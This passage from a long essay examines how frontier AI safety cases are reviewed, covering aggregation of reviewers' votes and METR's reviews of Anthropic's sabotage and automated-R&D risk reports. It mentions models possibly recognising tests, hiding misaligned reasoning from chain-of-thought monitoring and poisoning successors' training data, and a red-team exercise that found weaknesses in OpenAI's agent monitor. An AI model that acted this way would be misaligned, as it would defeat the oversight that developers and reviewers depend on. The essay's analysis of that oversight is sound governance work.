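Bias also affects which arguments get onto the list. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns of confirmation bias when engineers treat a safety case as paperwork and write it after the fact. No ranking of values would reveal this bias. Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety and other assurance cases, offers a better remedy. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that the method's users search for defeaters by writing counterclaims and counter-cases.

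So the objection is right about anyone who offers a ranking as a justification. A ranking explains a developer's decision, but the developer still has to defend it to the people at risk. The framework is more useful to critics, who can use it to infer which priorities the decision requires.

### Which disputes are about values

Searle's distinction suggests sorting disagreements by whether the two sides would still disagree if they knew all the facts. Atkinson and Bench-Capon offer a more detailed way to sort them, a list of 17 critical questions about any proposal to act. Some concern facts, such as whether the circumstances are as described and whether the action would have the stated consequences. Others concern values, such as whether the action damages something else that people care about.

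A single phrase can combine a factual claim with a value judgment. In the road safety example, a critic could deny that there are more road deaths than there should be by disputing the count, or by accepting the count and calling it acceptable. "Severe harm" is ambiguous in the same way. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had to choose their own threshold for severe financial harm, and the trading firm Knight Capital's loss fell below it. Someone could accept the reported size of that loss and still prefer a lower threshold that would make it severe.

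Ranking safety against benefit is too crude to capture most people's views. If safety always comes first, a small risk of minor injury can block a cure for a serious disease, and if benefit does, a slight convenience can justify a risk of mass death. An analyst can instead split safety into preventing severe harm and preventing lesser harm, and let audiences rank benefit between the two. The result then depends on how the analyst defines severe harm.

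Most disputes over AI safety cases contain both kinds of disagreement:

| Dispute | What evidence could settle | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as severe harm | How much damage the model could do | How much damage is severe |
| Whether a threshold of 50 per cent on a virology test is too high | What a novice can do with a model that scores 30 per cent | How much help to a possible attacker is tolerable |
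| Whether the model recognised a test | Whether its score changes when it cannot tell that it is being tested | How much doubt is tolerable |
| Whether to keep test results secret | Whether publishing them would help criminals | How much secrecy the public should put up with |
| Whether a small addition to an existing danger is acceptable | Whether other models already provide the same help | Whether the existing danger excuses adding to it |

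The dispute about recognising the test is mostly factual, so a developer should not present it as a difference in outlook. The developer should also not present its own definition of severe harm as a technical finding, because that definition depends mostly on values.

There seems to be no published value-based analysis of a frontier AI safety case. The nearest applications come from trade and regulation. *Value-based argumentation for designing and auditing security measures*, by Burgemeestre, Hulstijn and Tan, uses the approach to discuss conflicts over physical safety and security in cross-border shipments, where the parties make incompatible demands. *Value-based argumentation for justifying compliance*, by the same researchers, applies it to companies that must justify their controls to a regulator. Both situations resemble that of a developer defending its safeguards, though neither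 involves a comparable risk of catastrophe.

Existing tools for safety cases would need only a small addition to record the values behind objections. An Assurance 2.0 case includes claims, evidence, arguments and defeaters, but no label for the value at stake. If reviewers added one to each defeater, using "truth" for the factual ones, a developer could see which objections need another test and which need a decision about priorities.

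## Combining the verdicts of several reviewers

When reviewers disagree about parts of a safety case, "the reviewers accept the safety case" could mean that most of them accept its conclusion, or that each step of its argument has majority support. The same votes can make one of these true and the other false.

Suppose a developer's inability argument has two premises and works only if both are true. The first is that experts have listed every ability a model would need to cause a catastrophe. The second is that this model has none of the abilities on the list. Three reviewers vote as follows:

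| | Is the list complete? | Does the model lack the abilities? | Accept the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the panel accepts both premises and rejects what follows from them. Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges and called it the doctrinal paradox. Most judges may find that a contract was valid, and most may find that the defendant's conduct would breach such a contract, though only one judge believes both and would hold the defendant liable. The philosopher Philip Pettit gave the problem a more general name, the discursive dilemma, because it can affect any group that reasons from premises to a conclusion.

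The dilemma takes a different form when either premise is enough on its own. Suppose the developer argues that filters block dangerous virology questions, that vetting keeps out dangerous users, and that either safeguard alone would make the release safe.

| | Do the filters work? | Does the vetting work? | Accept the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
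| Reviewer 3 | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

A majority can therefore accept a safety case with several layers of defence even though most reviewers distrust each layer. Whether this matters depends on why they distrust the layers. If Reviewer 2 has found a prompt that gets past the filters, and Reviewer 1 knows that criminals can buy vetted accounts, both layers have failed, and the two reviewers would realise this if they shared what they knew. If their doubts are hunches, while their yes votes rest on careful tests, the majority may well be right. Reviewers should exchange defeaters before they vote, because a vote gives a demonstrated flaw and a vague worry the same weight.

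Layered arguments also tend to assume that the layers fail independently, and nobody votes on that assumption. Two safeguards that each miss one attack in a hundred will together miss one in ten thousand only if the assumption holds. If the same trick gets past both, the second adds very little protection.

These conflicts are not rare. If three reviewers chose their answers to two premises at random, the pattern in the first table would occur in 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9 per cent. List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* reports that the equivalent figure approaches 25 per cent as the group grows. Conflicts are especially likely in long arguments, because small doubts about many premises add up. If each member of a large panel has a 90 per cent chance of accepting each of ten premises, independently of the others, the panel will almost certainly pass every premise.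 But each member has only a 35 per cent chance of accepting all ten, so the panel will almost certainly reject the conclusion.

### The impossibility theorem

A better rule than majority voting might seem to be the solution. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no rule can satisfy all of these conditions when a group judges two premises and their combination:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of individual views, as long as each person's views are coherent.
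- Anonymity: it makes no difference which people hold a view, only how many.
- Systematicity: the rule treats all statements alike, so two statements with the same support get the same verdict.
- Collective rationality: the group accepts either each statement or its denial, never accepts both, and accepts whatever follows from the statements it has accepted.

The votes in the first table prove this for three reviewers. Two of them accept that the list is complete, two accept that the model lacks the abilities, and two accept that these premises are not both true. Anonymity and systematicity require the panel to treat these three statements the same way. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it has to accept the denial of the third, which is that both premises are true, even though it has accepted neither premise.

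A panel therefore has to give up at least one condition. It gives up universal domain if it relies on discussion to bring the reviewers' views into line. They need not agree completely, because majority voting works for an odd number of reviewers if they can be lined up so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The majority then agrees with the middle reviewer about every statement. Reviewers can be lined up this way if they differ only in how strict they are, but not if they doubt different premises, as in the first table. Pressure to agree may also make a reviewer drop a sound objection.

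If the panel gives up anonymity, one person, such as the chair, decides when the votes conflict, perhaps with a right of appeal. If it gives up systematicity, it can use premise voting, where it votes on the premises and derives the conclusion from the results.

The panel could also leave some statements undecided. List and Pettit report that a group voting on *k* statements avoids contradiction if it accepts only those with more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes. For two premises and a conclusion, that is more than two-thirds, so all three reviewers would have to agree. For ten premises and a conclusion, any panel with fewer than twelve members would have to be unanimous. List and Pettit think such a rule would paralyse most groups. The rule is more practical for a safety case, because an undecided conclusion counts against the developer.

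The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes another approach, which computer scientists borrowed from work on merging databases. The panel chooses the coherent set of answers that differs least, in total, from the reviewers' answers. With the votes in the first table, the three reviewers' sets of answers tie, so somebody still has to choose among them.

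### Which mistakes each rule makes likelier

Premise voting can be compared with conclusion voting, in which the panel votes only on whether to accept the conclusion. Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, model reviewers who are all equally good at judging premises and who make their mistakes independently. If three such reviewers judge each premise correctly 80 per cent of the time, their panel's chances of accepting the conclusion are:

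| Rule | Both premises needed, both true | Both needed, one false | Either premise enough, one true | Either enough, both false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority on each premise | 80% | 9% | 91% | 20% |
| Majority on the conclusion | 70% | 7% | 93% | 30% |
| All three accept the conclusion | 26% | 0.4% | 59% | 5% |

The second and fourth columns of percentages show how often the panel accepts an unsound case. When the argument needs both premises, conclusion voting is stricter, because a majority that accepts the conclusion must also accept each premise. When either premise is enough, premise voting is stricter. A cautious panel could therefore require majorities for both the conclusion and premises that are enough to support it. The panel would then reject the safety case in both earlier examples, but it would also reject more safe systems.

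Alabert and Farré compared three majority-based rules for arguments that need both premises, and found premise voting the best if wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a claim are equally bad. If one mistake is worse, the best rule depends on how much worse it is and how competent the reviewers are. The two mistakes are unlikely to be equally bad for a frontier AI safety case, since wrongly accepting one could lead to a catastrophe and wrongly rejecting one would delay a product.

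Reviewers may also be better at judging the conclusion than the premises, or the reverse. List gives the example of a space agency's board deciding whether a shuttle is safe. Each expert may sense that something is wrong without knowing which component is faulty. If three experts each suspect a different component, every component passes by two votes to one, so premise voting clears a shuttle that all three consider unsafe. The same could happen if three reviewers each suspected a different weakness in a model's safeguards.

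But someone who judges each of two premises correctly 65 per cent of the time has only a 42 per cent chance of recognising that both are true. A large panel of such people would almost always reject a sound case if they voted on the conclusion, but would usually accept it if they voted on each premise separately.

Bovens and Rabinowicz add in *Democracy and Argument* that premise voting is better at reaching the right answer for the right reasons. Conclusion voting can reach the right answer by luck, such as when a reviewer rejects an unsound argument because of the wrong premise. It can therefore be right more often overall when the panel is small, its members are not very competent and few candidates meet the standard. Panels reviewing frontier AI safety cases may well be small, but if they misidentify the flaw in a case, the developer will fix the wrong thing.

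Requiring unanimous approval for a release has the same effect as giving each reviewer a veto, provided every reviewer votes yes or no. An abstention blocks the release only under the unanimity rule. The two rules can also differ once a model is in use. One worried reviewer can take the model down if each has a veto over its continued use, but if withdrawal requires a unanimous vote, one lenient reviewer can keep a dangerous model available.

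All the percentages above assume that the reviewers make mistakes independently. If three reviewers rely on the same misleading test results from the developer, they may all make the same mistake, and even a unanimity rule would then offer little protection.

### How people can manipulate the vote

Premise voting gives reviewers a reason to misreport their views. In the first table, Reviewer 2 believes the argument is unsound, but it would pass under premise voting. Reviewer 2 can get it rejected by falsely voting that the list is incomplete, which defeats the first premise. Conclusion voting removes this incentive, because Reviewer 2 can best oppose the conclusion by honestly voting no.

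The developer can manipulate premise voting without influencing any reviewer, because it decides how to divide the argument into claims. The two premises in the first table pass separately, but two of the three reviewers would have rejected them as a single claim. A panel can protect itself by deciding which claims to vote on before it knows how its members will vote. Conclusion voting is less sensitive to how the developer divides the argument, but the developer can still influence the result if it chooses the reviewers.

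A reviewer with a veto can delay a competitor's product without the others' support, or can bargain, for example by withdrawing an objection in return for an unrelated concession. The panel can limit this misuse by requiring anyone who uses a veto to name a defeater, which the others can investigate. This requirement keeps most of the veto's benefit, since one reviewer who has found a real flaw should be able to stop a release that the others would approve.

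### Combining argument graphs

Researchers often draw Dung's arguments and attacks as a graph. In 2017, Bodanza, Tohmé and Auday surveyed the problems of collective argumentation, which combines several people's views of such graphs.

*Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* (Awad, Booth and colleagues, 2014) studies people who agree on the graph of which arguments attack which, but not on which arguments to accept. Each person labels every argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. To be coherent, they must accept an argument exactly when they reject all its attackers, and reject it exactly when they accept at least one of them. The group then gives each argument its most common label.

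This rule treats all people equally and all arguments equally, and it never accepts both an argument and its attacker. Everyone who accepts one must reject the other, so if the group accepted both, each would need more acceptances than the other, which is impossible.

But the panel can reject an argument without accepting any objection to it. Suppose the reviewers in the first table consider two objections to the developer's argument: that the list is incomplete and that the model has one of the abilities. Two reviewers reject the argument, but each accepts a different objection, so the panel rejects both objections. The developer would learn that its argument had failed, but not which objection to answer.

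Awad and colleagues prove four impossibility theorems, one of which covers this example. For some graphs, and any group whose size is a multiple of three, no rule can do all of the following: handle every set of coherent labels that produces no ties, treat people and arguments equally, give coherent results, and use only labels that somebody chose for that argument. If the panel drops the last requirement, it can label the argument and both objections undecided even though no reviewer did, which may fairly describe a panel that cannot agree on what is wrong.

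Giving each argument its most common label always produces a coherent set of labels if, for each argument, a reviewer's label for it determines their labels for all its attackers. Safety cases will often fail to meet this condition, because critics can raise unrelated objections to the same claim.

Reviewers may also disagree about the graph, for instance about whether a failed test undermines a claim. Suppose three reviewers are considering arguments A, B and C. The first thinks A attacks B and B attacks C, the second thinks B attacks C and C attacks A, and the third thinks C attacks A and A attacks B. Each reviewer can work out which arguments to accept. But if the panel keeps every attack that two reviewers recognise, the result is a loop in which A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A. By Dung's definitions, nobody can defend any of the three arguments. *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss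 and Grandi, 2016) recounts research on which ways of combining graphs avoid creating such loops.

### What the panel should publish

List describes two opposing views on whether a group must agree on the reasons for its decisions. The first is that the group should decide only what to do, because people can often agree on an action even when they could never agree on the reasons for it. The second is that a decision is legitimate only if the group also agrees on the reasons and states them publicly.

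If a panel publishes only its verdict on the conclusion, outsiders cannot tell what would overturn it. In the second example, Reviewer 1 accepts the release because of the filters. If someone later finds a way past them, Reviewer 1 no longer has a reason to accept the release, and the majority disappears. Outsiders who had seen the individual votes would know this immediately. Bovens and Rabinowicz similarly note that premise voting makes a decision easier to contest because it makes the reasons public.

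Publishing only a verdict on the argument can mislead in other ways. The panel in the first example could truthfully announce that it had accepted both premises, and most readers would conclude that it thought the model was safe. A panel may also reject an argument while believing its conclusion, much as METR accepted a conclusion but rejected the support offered for it in a May 2026 review. Readers might then mistake a criticism of the developer's reasoning for a warning about the model.

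It is therefore better to publish both, along with each reviewer's votes on the premises and the conclusion. Totals are not enough, because two votes out of three for each premise could mean that the same two reviewers accept the whole argument, or that only one does. If reviewers fear pressure from the developer, the panel can number them instead of naming them. It can also withhold details that would help an attacker.

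A panel without power over the decision can report its disagreements this way and leave them unresolved. An adjudicator's panel has to reach a ruling. It should choose its voting rule before it sees the case, because choosing the rule after the votes are in may also decide the result.

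## Third-party evaluators: review without the power to decide

Private organisations do much of the outside review of frontier AI safety cases, but they cannot decide whether a case is accepted. METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports five times since October 2025. Each time, METR published its findings and Anthropic decided what to do about them.

### How a review differs from an audit

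People use several words for this kind of work, and they promise different things:

- An auditor checks a company's claims or conduct against criteria fixed beforehand, and normally has a right to see the relevant records and a duty to report the result.
- A certifier declares that a product or company meets a standard, so that other people can rely on the certificate without studying the evidence.

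METR says in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, the OpenAI and Anthropic models it examined in its early work. It did that work under confidentiality agreements and had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody formally expected its findings to inform a release decision.

Auditors would also lack criteria to check against. An auditor could confirm that a developer surveyed its staff about a model's abilities, for example, but there is no agreed standard for judging whether such a survey is good enough. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving personal views, argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is more urgent for outsiders to produce evidence, as scientists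 do, than to audit companies' claims.

### The first two reviews

In 2025, Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data. It also claimed more generally that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

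For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small team read the unredacted report and an internal Anthropic review of it, and questioned the company's staff in a shared chat channel. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions its review depended on. One was that the company had not penalised the model in training for misaligned reasoning in its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. Such training might teach a model to hide misaligned reasoning instead of abandoning it. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

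METR had no power to demand that correction. It obtained the correction by knowing what to ask, and an outsider with only the published report could not have done the same. METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers with employees who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It also could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much the computing power behind its models had grown.

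METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that never appeared in its chain of thought, though METR thought this unlikely and did not think it created a significant risk. The published review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems.

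The March 2026 review covered Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw a draft internal review, five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. Its main objection concerned Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour. The model might have recognised them as tests, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that they had missed, which suggested that they could have missed more. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

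### A survey of 16 staff

In May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field, but it rejected Anthropic's argument for that conclusion. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, and that AI research would serve as an early indicator for other fields.

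Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they could no longer show the limits of its abilities, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the surrounding tools.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 had put the chance of the model meeting the threshold at 40 per cent, they would all have chosen this answer. Anthropic could then have reported that nobody expected the model to meet the threshold, even though their average estimate was far from "very low".

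Five employees initially gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so the exercise could correct only mistakes that overstated the risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of these conversations.

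Anthropic wrote that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of them never directly answered the question. METR called this a significant issue in its original review. It removed the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text, and published both versions so that readers could compare them.

The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Its title named the safety level it would help rule in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR already doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work, because of its randomised trials with software developers.

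Even with better answers, the argument would have been incomplete. A model that cannot fully automate AI research could still speed it up dramatically, for instance by running every experiment while people chose the overall direction. Anthropic also had not explicitly argued that AI research would become automatable before dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity did. METR thought this was probably true, but said Anthropic should have argued for it.

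METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, because it had evidence from outside the report. Its own tests suggested that the model was not capable enough, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating research in a dangerous field. Without this evidence, METR would have requested much more information and might have rated some of the faults as critical.

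So METR believed the conclusion without endorsing the argument. But the months of public use came after the release, so they could not have helped anyone decide whether to release the model. A safety case that needed this evidence to be convincing did not justify the release. Anthropic also gave METR evidence that was not in the report, including examples of the model's mistakes. METR found it meaningful but still not sufficient without the outside evidence.

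### Just under two, or about two

The next two reviews covered different parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report, without the interviews and extra documents METR had used a year earlier.

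METR had much deeper access for the November review, which it published alongside its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that between 12 August and 29 October METR received test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

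The disagreement concerned Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which the company had clarified in April to mean a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities as a whole advance. According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

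METR therefore agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. These are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

The estimates are so uncertain that the gap between 1.97 and 2 means almost nothing. Most of METR's team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR's main statistical analysis gave 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

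Who has the burden of proof matters more. A model that may plausibly have crossed the threshold counts against Anthropic only if the company has to show that its models are below it. METR could point out this uncertainty, but Anthropic decided how its policy should treat it.

### Who controls the text

METR sees confidential material, so Anthropic checks what METR publishes. The terms of these checks have varied considerably. They were particularly loose for *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5* (METR, 2026), which reports tests of a model rather than reviewing a risk report. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR then approved the final text.

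| METR publication | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 review | Check it before publication, under a confidentiality agreement | Changed nothing |
| May 2026 review | Redact sensitive information, or veto publication | Redacted nothing |
| September 2026 summary of tests | Review and edit the draft | METR approved the final text |
| October 2026 review | Redact any part, or veto publication | Redacted nothing; METR made minor changes after its comments |
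| November 2026 review and assessment | Redact non-public information, while METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on it | Removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative for the assessment |

METR said in May that it wanted future terms to allow redactions but no general veto. Anthropic moved in that direction in October. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space, and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. The October review came out five days after the announcement, but still under the old terms.

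A developer that can veto a review's publication can suppress the verdict. This power is more dangerous than the power to redact the reasons, especially if nobody knows that a review is taking place. In May, Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders would at least have noticed if the review had never appeared.

The November terms were better for METR, but its readers could check less of its work than before. This was partly because METR had deeper access, and a reviewer who sees more confidential information has to leave more out. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had removed. According to Brinsa, METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

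Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a serious reason, because faster progress elsewhere might add to the risk METR was assessing. But outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted evidence it applies to, and Anthropic, which benefits from the secrecy, decides what qualifies. In 2025, Anthropic had asked METR to comment publicly on whether the redactions in Anthropic's own risk report were justified, and METR concluded that on balance they were. A similar opinion from someone outside Anthropic and METR would have been useful in November.

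Another remedy is to show the full text to somebody with the legal power to demand it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. He would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting the assessment at all.

### Who chooses the reviewer

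When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it committed to getting external reviews of its risk reports in certain circumstances. The reviewers would be experts without major conflicts of interest, would see the report with few or no redactions, and would comment publicly. Anthropic said its models did not yet require such reviews, and described the ones it was already arranging as pilots.

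Version 3.2 of the policy, which took effect in April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust regular briefings and the power to request an external review and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The trust can therefore turn down a reviewer it considers weak or too friendly, but the company decides which candidates it considers. The trust is also part of Anthropic's governance, and its role in reviews depends on a policy that the company revised three times between February and May.

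Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong. They also need independence, so they should not own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, Anthropic works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It is also in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

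Other developers also bring in outsiders, though often to test a model or a safeguard rather than to review a written safety argument. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside the companies. OpenAI answered a checklist of METR's assumptions about GPT-5, similar to the one Anthropic later completed, and METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Google DeepMind published its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the six outsiders who reviewed it had no access to confidential evidence.

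In October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tried to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses. They also found that, when the exercise began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI has since said that it monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. As with Anthropic's correction in 2025, the outsiders had no authority to order a change.

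In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies including Anthropic pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A developer could satisfy this pledge by giving an evaluator anything from the access METR had in November to a quick read of a finished report.

### Proposals for stronger review

Homewood, Williams and colleagues, several of them at GovAI, recommend in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) that an outside party assess the narrower question of whether a company is following its own safety framework. They set out options, from minimalist to comprehensive, for who conducts the review, what evidence reviewers see, how much reviewers disclose and how the findings affect the company's decisions. They acknowledge that reviews cost money and create security risks, and that a bad result could damage a company's reputation.

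A compliance reviewer has a text to check the company against, which METR often lacked. In the November dispute, such a reviewer could have ruled on whether Anthropic followed its policy for handling a plausible crossing of its threshold. But a company can comply perfectly with a weak framework, so compliance review cannot replace examining the safety case. Compliance review also gives companies a reason to write vague promises, which are easier to keep.

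*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) calls for outsiders to verify developers' claims and evaluate their practices against relevant standards, using secure access to non-public information. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support. They range from an audit of limited duration to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors.

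These levels would help readers interpret a favourable finding. METR's October 2026 review depended entirely on Anthropic's account of its own evidence, so it could only show whether the argument was sound assuming that account was honest. The 2025 review went a little further with its checklist and single interview. Neither could have ruled out determined deception, and neither claimed to. A label stating these limits at the top of each review would prevent people from treating all five as equally strong. A higher level requires more intrusive access, which companies would have to grant voluntarily unless a law required it.

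Licensing would supply the legal requirement. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, proposes that a government set the outcomes AI companies must achieve and license private regulators to secure them. Each company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators could compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that failed to deliver the outcomes. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be among the regulated companies.

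A licensed verifier could have the power that METR lacks, because a company without its approval would be breaking the law. But if companies choose their verifier, they may pick the most lenient one, and verifiers may compete by being lenient. The government then has to supervise the verifiers closely enough to notice, which takes some of the expertise it hoped to find in the private sector. Supervision is harder because catastrophes are rare, so a lax verifier of frontier AI could have a perfect record until its first disaster.

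### Can a reviewer chosen by the developer support acceptance?

Critics of private review could argue as follows:

1. A favourable review supports accepting a safety case only if the reviewer would have reported bad news.
2. A reviewer that the developer chose depends on the developer.
3. A dependent reviewer cannot be trusted to report bad news.
4. So a favourable review from a reviewer that the developer chose does not support acceptance.

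Third-party evaluators can review a safety case, but they cannot decide to accept it on the developer's behalf. The debate is about whether their review gives the decision-maker, or the public, a good reason to accept it.

The first premise is right about verdicts given without reasons. Suppose a reviewer approves 90 per cent of sound safety cases and 80 per cent of unsound ones. Its approval multiplies the odds that a case is sound by only 1.125. If it approved just 30 per cent of unsound cases, its approval would triple the odds. But a review may contain reasons that readers can assess for themselves. For example, anyone can see that an answer of "below 50 per cent" does not establish a very low risk, regardless of who pointed this out or who chose that reviewer.

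The second premise is truer of some kinds of dependence than others. METR ran its September tests under an unpaid agreement, and in August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It is therefore unlikely to need a fee from Anthropic, although donors can have interests of their own. But METR says that AI companies give it free access to their models and tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering.

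A reviewer can replace lost income more easily than lost access, because it can look for other clients but only Anthropic can let it see inside Anthropic. The October arrangement gives METR more to lose, and staff who share an office with the people they assess may come to adopt their views. Keeping a distance would protect METR's independence but deprive it of the knowledge that makes its reviews worth reading. Fixed-term access that a developer could not withdraw in response to criticism would ease this conflict.

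In 2025, METR said it was reasonable for Anthropic to expect to review what METR published, given what Anthropic had shared. METR's informal understanding was that Anthropic would check for leaks of confidential information, but that conclusions about safety did not need Anthropic's approval. Anthropic kept to this, but METR would have had little recourse if it had not. Written terms, like those that let METR disclose redactions in November, make evaluators less dependent on a developer's goodwill.

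The third premise is too strong. METR has twice challenged Anthropic, which a reviewer that only wanted to please the developer would not have done. In May, when Anthropic could have vetoed the review, METR published its finding that the company's evidence was inadequate. In November, it challenged Anthropic on whether a threshold had been crossed. Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further and wrote that the models seemed to have crossed it already.

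METR agreed in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026 that the catastrophic risk was low, perhaps simply because it was. METR has criticised arguments and thresholds, but this record does not show how it would act if it concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to release. When a developer can veto publication, the public also sees only the reviews that the developer allowed.

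Cotra's answer to the problem of friendly evaluators is to publish the evidence, so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators as well as the developer. This is the best answer, because readers who can examine the evidence have less need to know how independent the reviewer is. Readers could examine it fully for much of the May review, where METR described the survey question by question. In November they could see only part of the evidence and had to rely on METR's record of disagreeing with Anthropic in public.

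## Government institutes as reviewers, advisers or adjudicators

A private evaluator such as METR sees what a developer agrees to show it. A government institute could have more power, because a state can compel companies to hand over evidence and can forbid a release. Four questions show how much of that power an institute really has:

- Can it demand evidence?
- Must the decision-maker hear it before deciding?
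- Can it block a release, or reverse one?
- Can anyone appeal against its ruling?

An institute is a reviewer if nobody has to consider its findings, however good its tests are. It is an adviser if the decision-maker must consider its recommendation but may reject it, and an adjudicator if it can block or reverse a release by ruling on the dispute. How well a body can do its job depends partly on its access to evidence and on whether its decisions can be appealed. An adjudicator that cannot demand evidence has to rule on whatever the parties choose to show it, and if nobody can appeal, its mistakes stand.

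An adjudicator hears both sides and gives a ruling that answers their arguments. Someone can have the power to block a release without doing this, such as a minister who halts one after a worried phone call.

### The British and American institutes

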